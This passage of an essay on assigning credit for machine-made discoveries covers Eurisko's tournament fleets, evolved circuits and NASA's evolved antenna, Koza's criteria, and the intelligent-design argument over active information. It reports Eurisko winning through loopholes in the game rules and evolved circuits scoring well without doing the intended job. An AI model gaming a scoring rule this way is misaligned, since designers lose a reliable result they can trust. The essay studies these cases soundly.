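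The fleet that Lenat entered in the national tournament in July 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small missile weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 big ships. In the first exchange of fire in a typical battle, Eurisko's side lost about 15 ships and the opponent lost 5, which left 81 against 15. After three more exchanges it was 46 against 1. The fleet also had a tiny, very agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. Eurisko had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a simulated battle and nothing could destroy it. In the final, Lenat pointed out that if he were losing he could leave this ship in front, withdraw the rest for repairs, and start the battle again, and his opponent surrendered after doing some calculations.

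The organisers changed the rules, including a ban on repairs, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet made up mostly of fast ships with no armour. Lenat admitted that Eurisko had learnt little about real naval warfare and had mainly found oddities in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. The game's designers saw these as loopholes, but the fleet met Lenat's goal of winning.

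There is unusually good evidence that the 1981 design was unforeseen. The starting fleet shows what Lenat thought a good design looked like, and he reports that the game's designers had also settled on about 20 huge ships after modelling the problem on a computer. Nobody connected with Eurisko had played the game before. The design was not beyond human players, though, because the runner-up had a similar but less extreme fleet.

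### Sixty per cent to Lenat

Lenat wrote, as is often repeated, that the final crediting of the win "should be about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO", and added that neither could have won alone. He based this on how he had supervised the search. Every 12 hours or so of machine time, usually in the morning after an overnight run, he went through Eurisko's rules, removed those he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. By the time he wrote, Eurisko had spent 1,300 hours on the game, enough for roughly a hundred such sessions.

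Lenat credited Eurisko with all the innovative designs and with recognising the importance of most of them. He said he had recognised the importance of the others himself, and had caught mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of the program's time. His percentages for dividing the credit are an impression, and in his account of the fleets he does not compare supervised runs with unsupervised ones. Such a comparison would have shown whether Eurisko would have found the winning fleet without him, only more slowly, or needed his guidance to find it.

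### The inspiring set and fine-tuning

Graeme Ritchie, one of AM's two critics, later proposed a more careful way to assess what a builder had put into a program. He used the term "inspiring set" for the known examples that guided the builder, whether or not they appear in the code. A program that only reproduces its inspiring set deserves little credit for originality. Simon Colton, Alison Pease and Ritchie then suggested measuring fine-tuning, the extent to which the builder chose the program's knowledge to yield particular results.

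In a simplified example, a builder studies four concepts (even numbers, squares, primes and multiplication) and then writes a program with three rules. The program produces ten valuable concepts, including those four, so six of the ten lie outside the inspiring set. Without the first rule, the program loses five of the ten concepts. Without the second it loses four, and without the third it loses only primes. The first two rules look general, but the third looks like something the builder added to get primes, and adding a rule that yields only one known result is close to writing that result into the program.

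By this standard, AM's most famous results count for least. Lenat knew about primes, unique factorisation and Goldbach's conjecture before he began, and he used primes to explain how to find rules. The numbers with unusually many divisors count for more, because he had not known about them. It is harder to judge whether Lenat fine-tuned AM to get its results. AM had about 250 rules and produced about 125 new concepts that he did not consider losers. Having only two rules for each success might suggest that the rules were tailored to the results, but one rule can contribute to many discoveries, and 121 of the rules applied to any concept at all. Settling the question would require removing the rules one by one and rerunning the program. Lenat did vary AM's numbers and starting concepts, and found that it withstood the changes better than he had expected. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich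 nevertheless called AM a "methodological failure", because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed.

Eurisko does better on the first test, since its winning fleet looked very little like the one Lenat gave it. But neither test covers his morning sessions, because both concern what a builder supplies before the run. Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, argues that outputs alone cannot show whether a machine is creative, and that it also matters whether the machine observes the consequences of its actions and redefines the problem in response. Eurisko learnt from the outcomes of its simulated battles, but Lenat chose the problem and helped decide each morning which lessons to keep.

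## A circuit and an antenna designed by evolutionary search

Lenat went through Eurisko's rules every morning while it ran, but Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, left his own search alone. Thompson (1997) reports in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that the search took two to three weeks, during which he worked on a different project. It produced a circuit that could distinguish two tones without a clock, which many people had thought impossible. Thompson could only partly explain how the circuit worked.

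A similar search for an oscillator later produced radio receivers by accident, and in 2006 NASA launched an antenna whose shape came from an evolutionary program. The circuit and the receivers depended on physics that their designers had not modelled. The antenna's designers had modelled its physics but did not foresee its shape.

### Telling two tones apart

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. The chip had a 64 × 64 grid of cells, each of which could perform a simple logical operation and exchange signals with its four neighbours. He used only a 10 × 10 corner of the grid. Eighteen bits set what each cell did and what drove its outputs, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. None of the about 10^542 possible strings could damage the chip, so he did not need to exclude any.

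The input was a square wave, a voltage that switches between high and low, at 1,000 or 10,000 cycles per second. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave with a clock or with components outside the chip, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the input lasted 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. The task was roughly like telling a couple of days from a few hours using parts that react in about a second.

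The search began with 50 random strings. To score one, the program loaded it into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage during each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the score was

|k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀|,

where S₁ is the total for the 1,000-cycle bursts, S₁₀ is the total for the 10,000-cycle bursts, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed a lot between the tones, whichever tone gave the higher voltage. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The program made the other 49 from the higher-ranked strings, often by splicing two together, and changed an average of 2.7 bits in each. Over 5,000 generations it ran about 250,000 tests, and at five seconds each these took up nearly all the running time.

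In earlier experiments, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the chip's threshold for a logical 1. Those searches failed, and he concluded that the score had to reflect very small improvements. Without the constants k₁ and k₂, a circuit that passed its input straight through to its output got a small undeserved score, and the search never got beyond such circuits. Thompson set the constants so that these circuits scored zero.

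The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts and ranked first only because of noise in the measurements. By generation 220, the best circuit more or less copied its input. By generation 1,400, its output was mostly high for the lower tone and mostly low for the higher one, and by generation 2,800 the pattern had reversed. The last stray spikes in the output disappeared at about generation 4,100.

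Thompson wrote that some of the waveforms produced during the search would have looked "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Each cell is a group of transistors whose voltage varies continuously, but digital designers treat its output as either 0 or 1. They follow rules, such as making signals wait for a clock, so that the values in between don't matter. Thompson's search had no such rules, and its score depended only on the measured voltage.

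### Unconnected cells and an unexplained timer

To find out which cells the circuit used, Thompson first traced every path by which a cell could affect the output, which eliminated about half of the circuit. He then fixed cells at constant values and kept each change only if the circuit worked as well as before. By his count the circuit used only 32 cells. But he also found cells he could not fix without harming the circuit, although no path led from them to the output. Fixing one of those in the top left corner caused stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing one at the bottom right severely impaired the circuit, even though no other cell received the signal he had fixed. Two connections that the circuit did use ran through that cell.

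Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Later tests showed that the cells lay on or next to the paths of signals that had to arrive with very specific delays, so disturbing the cells disrupted the timing.

The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. During the search the chip was at about 31°C, plus or minus 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When Thompson heated it to 43°C, and when he cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the two tones was no longer steady. This was to be expected, because the circuit could measure time only against the speed of its own components, which changes with temperature.

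When Thompson loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same type. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures, so that a circuit could not do well by relying on the peculiarities of one chip.

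Later measurements showed that the circuit settled on its answer within 200 nanoseconds of the input voltage falling, and that the answer depended on how long the voltage had been high. Something in the circuit must have been keeping time while the voltage was high, yet nobody could detect any activity during that period. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, say the mechanism was possibly parasitic capacitance, the small unintended ability of wires and transistors to store charge.

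Thompson's program started from random strings, and nobody wrote the final circuit into it. The search was able to reach that circuit, and it did what Thompson had asked for. But the code, the data and the random seed did not determine the result, because the scores also depended on the particular chip and the room temperature. The same program with the same seed might have ended with a different circuit on another chip.

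Thompson did foresee part of this, since he had set out to let the search use the natural behaviour of silicon freely. He did not know how the search would use it, and he was still guessing after he had the circuit. He deserves credit for asking the question, leaving out the clock and devising a score that worked, and the search deserves credit for the arrangement of cells.

### An oscillator search that produced a radio

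Paul Layzell built a board of programmable switches that could connect electronic components in any combination. He fitted it with ten transistors and ran a search for a circuit that would oscillate at 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers usually time an oscillator with a capacitor, but he left capacitors out. The score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over 20 readings, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of those readings, and k is a constant. The second term rewards a steady frequency close to the target. The first rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell included it because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, and in preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation the search had nothing to build on.

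Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. According to Bird and Layzell's reconstruction, these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. The circuit board's copper tracks acted as an aerial. Holding a hand near one of these circuits raised its output voltage.

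The radio exploited a loophole, since it scored well without being an oscillator. The scoring also gives some evidence of what the designers expected. They gave no frequency reward below 60 cycles per second, to avoid mistaking the 50-cycle hum of British mains electricity for oscillation. They had therefore guarded against one source of outside interference, but had not foreseen interference from the computers.

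Other circuits depended on their surroundings in stranger ways. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because current flowed through it to ground. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after Layzell reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but they failed if he set the switches in a different order.

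Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced the radio, because the programmer must decide in advance which outside influences a simulated circuit can respond to. They knew of only one earlier device that had built a new sensor in a comparable way. In 1958 the cybernetician Gordon Pask grew iron threads between electrodes in a chemical solution and gave the system more current when it behaved as he wanted. After about half a day it could distinguish between tones of 50 and 100 cycles per second.

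Their argument is convincing about the radio, since nobody simulating ten transistors would have thought to include the computers across the room. Simulations can still produce surprises, as the double-copying programs in Avida showed, but those surprises follow from rules that somebody wrote. The radio depended on signals that appeared nowhere in the code. The search could reach it only if the search space includes the circuit board and the room, and the designers had described that space as connections between transistors.

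### The Space Technology 5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission consisted of three satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing about 25 kilograms, which were to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an antenna for them. It had to weigh under 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. In every direction between 40° and 80° from the vertical, its gain had to be at least 0 decibels, meaning that its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The voltage standing wave ratio measures how much of the signal bounces back where the antenna meets its cable, and is 1 when nothing does. It had to be below 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and below 1.5 at the receiving frequency.

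The program represented a wire as a set of instructions for drawing it. One instruction added a straight piece of a given length, and others turned the drawing direction about one of three axes. For example, "forward 1 cm, turn 90°, forward 2 cm" gives an L-shape. The instructions formed a tree, so the wire could branch. Changing an early angle moves all the wire after it, so a small change to the instructions can alter the shape a lot. The program drew one arm this way and then added three copies, each rotated 90° from the last.

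A simulator calculated how each antenna would radiate, and the program multiplied three numbers to get a score. Lower scores were better. One number depended on the standing wave ratio, another depended on how far the gain departed from what the designers wanted, and the third counted the directions in which the gain was below the minimum. According to SpaceNews, the first design process took about 10 hours of computing. Jason Lohn, who worked on the antenna at NASA's Ames Research Center, said that his team had told the program what performance the antenna should have. The performance was therefore programmed in, in the sense that the team asked for it, but that request did not specify the antenna's shape.

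The resulting antenna met the requirements and was already in testing when a change of launch arrangements put the satellites in a much lower orbit. The antenna now also had to work between 0° and 40° from the vertical, though it needed a gain of only −5 decibels there. This ruled out the four-armed design, which sends no signal straight up because of its symmetry.

More searching among four-armed antennas would not have solved this problem, and the program could not change the number of arms, so the designers switched to a single arm themselves. They also ruled out branches, which had been hard to build accurately. Because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, they changed the score to penalise uneven gain around the antenna instead of counting weak directions.

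They also gave each angle its own target gain, lower limit and weight. Each decibel of shortfall counted once down to the limit and three times below it. At 70° from the vertical, for the higher of the two frequencies, the target was 2 decibels, the limit was 0 and the weight was 4. A gain of 1.5 decibels at that angle gave a penalty of 0.5 × 4 = 2 points, and a gain of −1 gave (2 + 3 × 1) × 4 = 20. Directly overhead, a gain of −1 gave a penalty of only 2 points, because the weight was 0.4. Choosing these numbers took a lot of engineering judgment about which directions matter.

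The team changed the software, evolved the second antenna and had a prototype in less than a month. It was a single wire with a series of odd bends, and Linden and colleagues thought an expert designer would have been unlikely to produce it. Tests in a radio-absorbing chamber confirmed that it met the requirements. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006 with the evolved design as one of their antennas, and its designers called it the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

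### How it compared with the contractor's antenna

The mission had also hired a contractor, which designed a conventional antenna of four wires wound in a helix. Each satellite carried two antennas, so Linden and colleagues compared pairs on a mock-up. Efficiency was 38% with two conventional antennas, 80% with one of each kind, and 93% with two evolved antennas. The evolved antenna did not need the extra circuit that fed the helix's wires, and it took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the conventional one.

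These figures come from the team that evolved the antenna, whose accounts of the comparison differ. In the first round, the team built the best antennas from two programs. Hornby, Lohn and Linden say that both outperformed the contractor's antenna, but *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) calls them comparable to it. The labour saving is also smaller than a run of 10 hours might suggest, because people still had to set up the search and then build and test the antennas it found.

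In the NASA article *Computer scientists at NASA are building software programs that design hardware*, Bruce Blevins, of the New Mexico State University laboratory that built the conventional antenna, estimated that an experienced designer would need 12 years of full-time work to process 100,000 designs. This is probably true, but experienced designers examine far fewer designs and choose them more intelligently, which is how the contractor finished in about five person-months.

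### Designs that engineers cannot explain

An engineer can calculate the field around the antenna, and the calculation agrees with measurement, so the antenna is not mysterious in the way Thompson's timer is. It is harder to explain briefly why the wire bends where it does. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that novel evolved designs tended to puzzle engineers, but that can mean either that the physical cause was unknown or that it was known but had no simple design principle behind it.

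Thompson's method of evolving the raw settings of a chip largely fell out of use, partly because manufacturers did not document those settings for later chips. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a replication of his experiment on a newer chip, using open-source tools that have made the settings accessible again. The researchers evolved a working tone discriminator, so the original result was not specific to the chip Thompson used, which has been discontinued.

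At the end of 2024, Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University and his colleagues reported designs for wireless chips that resemble the antenna. They had trained a neural network to predict how patterns of metal on a chip would behave, and had used it to search for new patterns. The patterns look random, and Sengupta said that people could not really understand them. The underlying physics is ordinary electromagnetism, and engineers can check any of the patterns with a conventional simulation, but they have no design principle they could apply to the next chip by hand.

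### Koza's criteria and his ratio

John Koza, a computer scientist who pioneered the evolution of whole programs and circuit designs, wanted to judge such results by standards from outside AI research. He called a result "human-competitive" if it met at least one of eight criteria:

- It matches or improves on a patented invention, or would qualify for a patent itself.
- It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new.
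- It equals or beats an entry in an archive kept by an internationally recognised panel of experts.
- It is publishable as a new scientific result, regardless of the fact that a machine produced it.
- It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made steady progress.
- It equals or beats a result that counted as an achievement in its field when somebody first discovered it.
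- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
- It wins, or holds its own in, a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

Eurisko's tournament victories meet the last of these criteria. Lohn, Hornby and Linden entered the Space Technology 5 antenna for an award based on them, and could compare it unusually directly with human work because the contractor had also designed an antenna.

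The criteria don't require a result to be new. Lohn told Salon that a number of programs had arrived at designs other inventors had already patented, and under the first criterion a rediscovery of this kind counts as a success. That is reasonable as a test of ability, since the patent office had judged the invention worthwhile without knowing that a program would later produce it. For credit, though, the patent is prior art, and the earlier inventor keeps the claim to have thought of it first. (Whether a program can be an inventor in law is a separate question.)

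A result can be human-competitive even if people did nearly all the work. Koza and his colleagues therefore proposed an "artificial-to-intelligence" ratio, which compares what the automated method delivers with the intelligence its user supplies for that problem. Their example of a low ratio was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It delivered a great deal, but its team had spent years designing chips and software for chess.

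Neither part of the ratio has a unit of measurement, but the ratio can still rank two cases if one part is the same in both. For example, two people might get the same antenna from the same program. If the first supplied only the specification and the second also supplied a good starting shape, the program did more for the first person.

Koza's ratio is much less useful when both the numerator and the denominator differ. Suppose we use labour as a stand-in for both, and value the antenna at the contractor's five person-months. The evolutionary team put in three, so the ratio is about 1.7. If the team had previously spent 24 person-months developing the software (an invented figure), including them would lower the ratio to about 0.2. Counting only the redesign, at perhaps one person-month, would raise it to 5. Koza's definition refers to intelligence supplied for a particular problem, which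 seems to exclude general development work. This favours methods that have already had years of such work.

Labour is also a poor measure of how much an input mattered. Deciding to use one arm instead of four may have taken an afternoon, but without that decision the second search would have failed however long it ran.

The timing of Thompson's circuit came from a property of the silicon that neither he nor the program supplied, and that digital designers normally try to keep from affecting a circuit's behaviour. This is another difficulty for the ratio, which has one term for what people supply and one for what the program delivers, and so counts the silicon's contribution as the program's.

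## Evolution programs accused of containing their answers in advance

Nobody wrote Thompson's circuit or NASA's antenna into the program that produced it. Advocates of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of a designer, nevertheless argue that evolutionary searches succeed only because programmers build in information about the answers. They are mainly interested in biology, since a flaw in simulated evolution would help their case against natural evolution. But the argument would apply to any optimisation program. Two of its supporters, William Dembski and Robert Marks, have expressed it as a formula, which makes theirs one of the most exact versions of the claim that a program's results were "programmed in".

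### The weasel program

The critics' favourite example is a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker* in 1986. It starts with a random string of 28 characters, each a capital letter or a space. It makes many copies with occasional errors, keeps the copy that most resembles "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", a line from *Hamlet*, and repeats the process with that copy. In one run it reached the phrase in 43 generations.

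With 27 symbols available for each of 28 places, there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10^40. Specifying one of them takes 28 × log₂ 27, or about 133 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. A computer that guessed ten million strings a second would need about 4 × 10^25 years on average to find it.

The code of Dawkins's weasel program contains the phrase it searches for, so the program is no evidence that a search can find something its programmer did not know. Dawkins wanted to show how much faster it is to build on partial successes than to start afresh each time, and he warned that the program was misleading about evolution, which has no distant target. Critics may be wrong to treat other evolutionary programs as if they also contained their answers.

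### The no-free-lunch theorems

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any two search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. The critics start from this theorem.

A "problem" here is any way of giving each candidate a score. If there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, there are 2³ = 8 problems. One method tests A first, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. Another always tests C and then B. After two tests, each method has found a 1 in six of the eight problems. No other rule can do better, because whatever the scores so far, an untested candidate scores 1 in half of the problems that match them.

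The proof covers any finite number of candidates and scores, and it covers methods that make random choices. It compares methods by the number of different candidates they test, so it ignores repeats and computing time. So, on average, a program that always moves to a better neighbour finds high scores no more easily than one that always moves to a worse neighbour.

This sounds absurd because "all possible problems" includes so many that nobody would want to solve. In nearly all of them, the scores are like noise, and a good candidate's neighbours are no better than any others. The average counts every problem as equally likely, which Wolpert and Macready say is certainly not true of the problems people face. They add, however, that structure in a problem does not justify any particular method. The method has to match the structure, and somebody who chooses it without knowing the structure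 has no formal assurance that it will work, though it may do so through what they call a "fortuitous matching".

The 20-city program has a match of this kind. Reversing a stretch of a tour replaces only two of its 20 legs, so neighbouring tours tend to have similar lengths. The programmer can know this general fact without knowing the shortest tour. If each tour had an unrelated random length instead, the reversals would work no better than guessing.

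### Active information

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, propose a measure of how much a search gains from being suited to its problem. Let p be the chance that a blind search hits the target, and q the chance that the actual search does. The active information is

log₂(q/p).

They illustrate it with a lock that has five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. A single guess opens it with probability 1/100,000. Knowing that all five digits are even leaves 3,125 combinations and makes a guess 32 times more likely to succeed, so the knowledge counts as log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Wrong information can make the figure negative.

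For the weasel program, p is 1/27^28 for a single guess. The program is practically certain to reach the phrase if it runs long enough, so q is close to 1 and the active information is the full 133 bits. This compares a whole run with one guess, which is hardly fair. In *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009), the evolutionary biologist Joe Felsenstein instead compares the number of tries, using about 10^40 for blind guessing and about 728 for one version of the program, and gets about 124 bits.

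The difference of some 9 bits comes from making 728 guesses instead of one. By Dembski and Marks's formula, making Q random guesses instead of one adds about log₂ Q bits, as long as success remains unlikely. A monkey that types 1,024 phrases therefore has 10 bits more than a monkey that types one, although it knows no more about *Hamlet*. Dembski and Marks call those 10 bits information about the problem, which is odd because they reflect only the extra typing.

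Giving both searches the same number of tries avoids this. Dembski and Marks analyse a version of the weasel program that keeps every correct letter and redraws the wrong ones. After Q strings, its chance of having completed the phrase is

(1 − (26/27)^Q)^28.

With 100 strings this is about 0.52. The chance that 100 random strings include the phrase is about 8 × 10^−39, so the active information is about 126 bits. (Dawkins described no such locking of letters. His copies could lose a correct letter, although selection would usually favour a copy that had kept it.)

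Dembski and Marks's formula rightly gives the weasel program a very high figure for the help it had. They also draw a much more general conclusion, that evolutionary algorithms should not be described as creators of novel information, because the information comes from a programmer who has built knowledge of the problem into the search. They ask researchers to report how hard a problem would be for blind search and how much help their program had, a reasonable request that would improve many papers. But the formula contains only two probabilities, which don't show what the programmer knew.

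### Rewards for simpler functions in Avida

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment with no target program in the code. It used Avida, the system in which self-copying programs had unexpectedly doubled in length. Programs got extra processor time for performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings of 0s and 1s. The hardest was EQU ("equals"), which compares two strings and gives a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ.

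Only one of the 26 available instructions, *nand*, performed logic. It gives 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five *nands*, plus other instructions that move the strings to the right places. The reward for a function multiplied a program's energy by 2^n, where n is roughly the number of *nands* the function requires, so the simplest functions doubled the energy and EQU multiplied it by 32. The evaluator checked only a program's output strings, not the instructions that produced them.

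Every population began with copies of a program that could reproduce but could not perform any of the functions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations the researchers rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved, even though more distinct programs arose in those populations on average (about 21 million, compared with about 12 million in the first 50).

Dembski and Marks use "stair-step search" for a search that reaches a hard result by building on easier ones, and they attribute its success to knowledge of partial solutions. By that reasoning, Lenski and colleagues supplied EQU themselves when they rewarded the simpler functions. They expected the objection that they had "stacked the deck", and answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages.

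This is a good answer about biology, but it doesn't show that the rewards carried no information. The contrast between 23 successes and none shows that they mattered a great deal. Even after fifty failures, the baseline chance of success could be as high as about 6%. Raising it from 6% to 46% would be a gain of about 3 bits, and the true gain could be far larger.

The rewards did not amount to directions for building a particular program, however. The researchers withheld the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions, testing all 36 possible combinations with ten populations each. EQU still evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, and at least once under every combination, so no single reward or pair of rewards was necessary.

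The researchers also traced one population mutation by mutation. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed that function. Twenty-two of those 35 also served simpler functions, which supports the idea that evolution had reused existing parts. But the mutation just before the one that produced EQU had disabled NAND, one of the simplest functions, and had cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared, so EQU had depended on a change that the scoring penalised.

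The researchers had chosen EQU as an objective and had written a 19-instruction program that performed it, but they had not specified how the evolved programs would do it. The first EQU programs in the 23 populations ranged from 49 to 356 instructions in length, and different mutations completed the function in different populations. The researchers deserve a good deal of credit for the objective, including the ladder of rewards, but they did not know these programs in advance.

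### Thomas's shortest networks

In 2001 Dave Thomas, a physicist and programmer, wrote an evolutionary search for Steiner's problem, which asks for the shortest network of straight roads that connects a given set of points. Roads may also meet at junctions other than the given points. For four points at the corners of a rectangle, the shortest network looks like a bow tie, with two junctions inside the rectangle and a road between them.

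Thomas explained the program in *Target?* (2006), a post on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary biology. A string of 62 characters represented each network. Two digits gave the number of extra junctions, from none to four, and 24 gave the positions of the four possible junctions. The other 36 characters recorded which pairs of points had a road between them. The evaluator added up the lengths of the roads, or gave a penalty score of 100,000 if any fixed point was unconnected. It did not measure angles or favour any number of junctions.

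The search started with about 2,000 random networks and settled on a compact one within 100 to 200 generations. For Thomas's five-point problem, 62% of runs ended in the same network or its mirror image, neither of which was the shortest. About one run in 200 found the shortest network, which was 1,212 units long. A network with one fewer junction was only five units longer and appeared in 9% of runs.

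When Thomas described this work to Dembski in 2001, Dembski told him he was "front-loading" the solution. Thomas later challenged his critics to identify the "precise code snippet" that did so, and *Memo to physicist David Thomas* quotes the challenge on Dembski's own blog, Uncommon Descent. The scoring Thomas described has no such line. In *War of the Weasels*, Thomas (2010) reports a better objection, that "shorter is better" is itself the target because the solution is by definition the shortest network. He answers that asking for a vehicle to take people to the Moon and back does not produce the plans for Apollo.

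He is right, and the five-point results support him. If the scoring had contained a description of the shortest network, as the weasel program contains its phrase, we would not expect 199 of 200 runs to miss it. The critics are right only in saying that he asked the program for a short network.

A six-point problem gives better evidence. In August 2006, Thomas placed six points in a grid so that the shortest network would, he thought, be a "double bowtie" with a length of 1,839 units. He left the program running overnight and in the morning found much shorter networks. In the best one, which was the true solution, the two bowties were slightly twisted and shared a crooked road down the middle. The only record of what he expected is his own account, but he had designed the problem around the double bowtie.

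Thomas then gave readers of the blog a week to solve the same problem. Salvador Cordova, who wrote for Dembski's blog, had argued that aiming at the scoring rule meant aiming at the solution, just as shooting at a shirt means shooting at the person wearing it. Cordova tried to work out the answer with trigonometry and submitted the second-best shape. Fifteen other people found the shortest network, so humans could solve the problem. The contest doesn't prove that the scoring rule lacked the answer, but Cordova missed the answer even though he had the rule.

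Cordova had also posted his own program to show that an evolutionary search could contain its answer without appearing to. It was supposed to discover the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. According to Thomas, the code steered the search towards the list of whole numbers from 251 to 750, then added the list up and doubled the total, which always gives 500,500. Thomas established by reading the code that this program did have its answer written in. By the same test, Thomas's own program does not.

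Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2012), in *Climbing the Steiner Tree*, attribute the success of Thomas's program to his prior knowledge. He did supply some. For example, he knew that straight roads were enough, and he limited the number of junctions to four when the five-point solution needs three. Thomas complained in The Panda's Thumb (2016) that Winston Ewert had also criticised his program by substituting a much easier problem, the minimum spanning tree, which allows no extra junctions. Repeatedly adding the shortest road that joins two separate parts of the network solves that problem exactly, so a criticism based on it has little bearing on a program that must also work out where the junctions go.

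Cordova's last defence was that computers are simply fast. Thomas tested this by having a computer guess networks at random, at about 8,000 a second, or about 690 million a day. After dozens of hours it had not matched any of the efficient designs that the evolutionary search produced every 90 seconds, so the search's advantage did not come from speed alone. The program had plenty of active information, and the remaining disagreement is about where that information came from.

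### The search for a search

Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, extend the argument by asking how hard it is to find a good search in the first place. In a later version, Dembski, Marks and Ewert define a search only by a list of the probabilities that it ends at each candidate. They imagine drawing one such list at random from all possible lists. On average, a search drawn this way hits the target with probability p, the same as a single blind guess.

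At most a fraction p/q of searches can succeed with probability q or better, because otherwise the average chance of success would be higher than p. If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 2, no more than one search in 500 is that good. For the weasel program the fraction is about 1 in 10^40, which is 133 bits again. Active information now measures how unlikely one is to pick such a good search at random, and the implication is that a designer must have chosen it.

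In *Fitness surfaces and searches*, Felsenstein and English (2015) object that the lottery includes many searches unlike anything in nature. Most of them ignore fitness, and some systematically move towards worse candidates. Any process that favours fitter candidates is therefore rare in this collection, even if nobody designed it.

Their example is a creature with a DNA sequence 1,000 bases long. Each base can change in three ways, so the sequence has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by one base. The creature starts at a random sequence and moves to the fittest neighbour if that is an improvement. It therefore reaches the fittest sequence overall within one step if it starts at that sequence or one of its neighbours, which makes it 3,001 times as likely to succeed as a single random guess. This advantage equals about 11.6 bits, however the fitnesses are arranged.

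This part of the argument is weaker than it looks. A program that drew 3,001 different sequences at random and kept the fittest would have exactly the same chance, according to the no-free-lunch theorems. Tom English also simulated the creature with completely random fitnesses and found that it typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all others. Examining thousands of sequences and keeping the best should give about the same result.

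The arrangement of the fitnesses makes a much bigger difference. In the most favourable case, every sequence except the fittest has a fitter neighbour that is one step closer to the fittest. The creature can then reach the fittest sequence within 49 steps from about 1.2 × 10^107 starting points, which gives it about 356 bits of active information. It examines about 147,000 sequences on the way, and that many random draws would provide only 17 bits. Nearly all the rest comes from smoothness, which means that similar sequences have similar fitness.

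Felsenstein and English attribute smoothness in nature to ordinary physics, in which distant things affect each other only weakly. Felsenstein had earlier made the same point with a pebble in his back yard. Moving it shifts a few blades of grass but does not rearrange the trees and fences. If changing one of 1,000 bases were as disruptive as changing all of them, natural selection could not work. Who designed the laws of physics is a question for cosmologists, and asking it concedes that selection works under the laws we have.

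This reply only partly applies to computer programs, because somebody has to write the evaluator. In Avida the researchers chose the ladder of rewards, and the search failed without it. Thomas had less to arrange. If a junction moves by one unit, each road that meets there changes in length by at most one unit. This fact about distances would have helped his search whether or not he had thought about it.

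### Knowing the lock and knowing the combination

Dembski and Marks describe two kinds of help a person opening a safe might have. She might know something about the combination, such as that all its numbers are odd. Or she might know how the lock works, and listen to the tumblers as she turns the dial. Both kinds raise q, and the formula adds them together, even though a person who listens to the tumblers does not know the combination until the safe is nearly open.

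The weasel program contains its complete answer, while Thomas's program could only compare the lengths of networks. Avida's rewards fall somewhere in between, because the researchers knew that simple logic functions are useful parts of harder ones. A high figure for active information shows that a search suits its problem, but finding out what the programmer knew requires reading the code and any record of what she expected.

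Dembski still defends the general principle. *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), an ID The Future podcast episode, presents it as a law that a search only redistributes information from existing sources. Thomas's six points and the rules of geometry did determine the shortest network, but he had expected a different one, the double bowtie.

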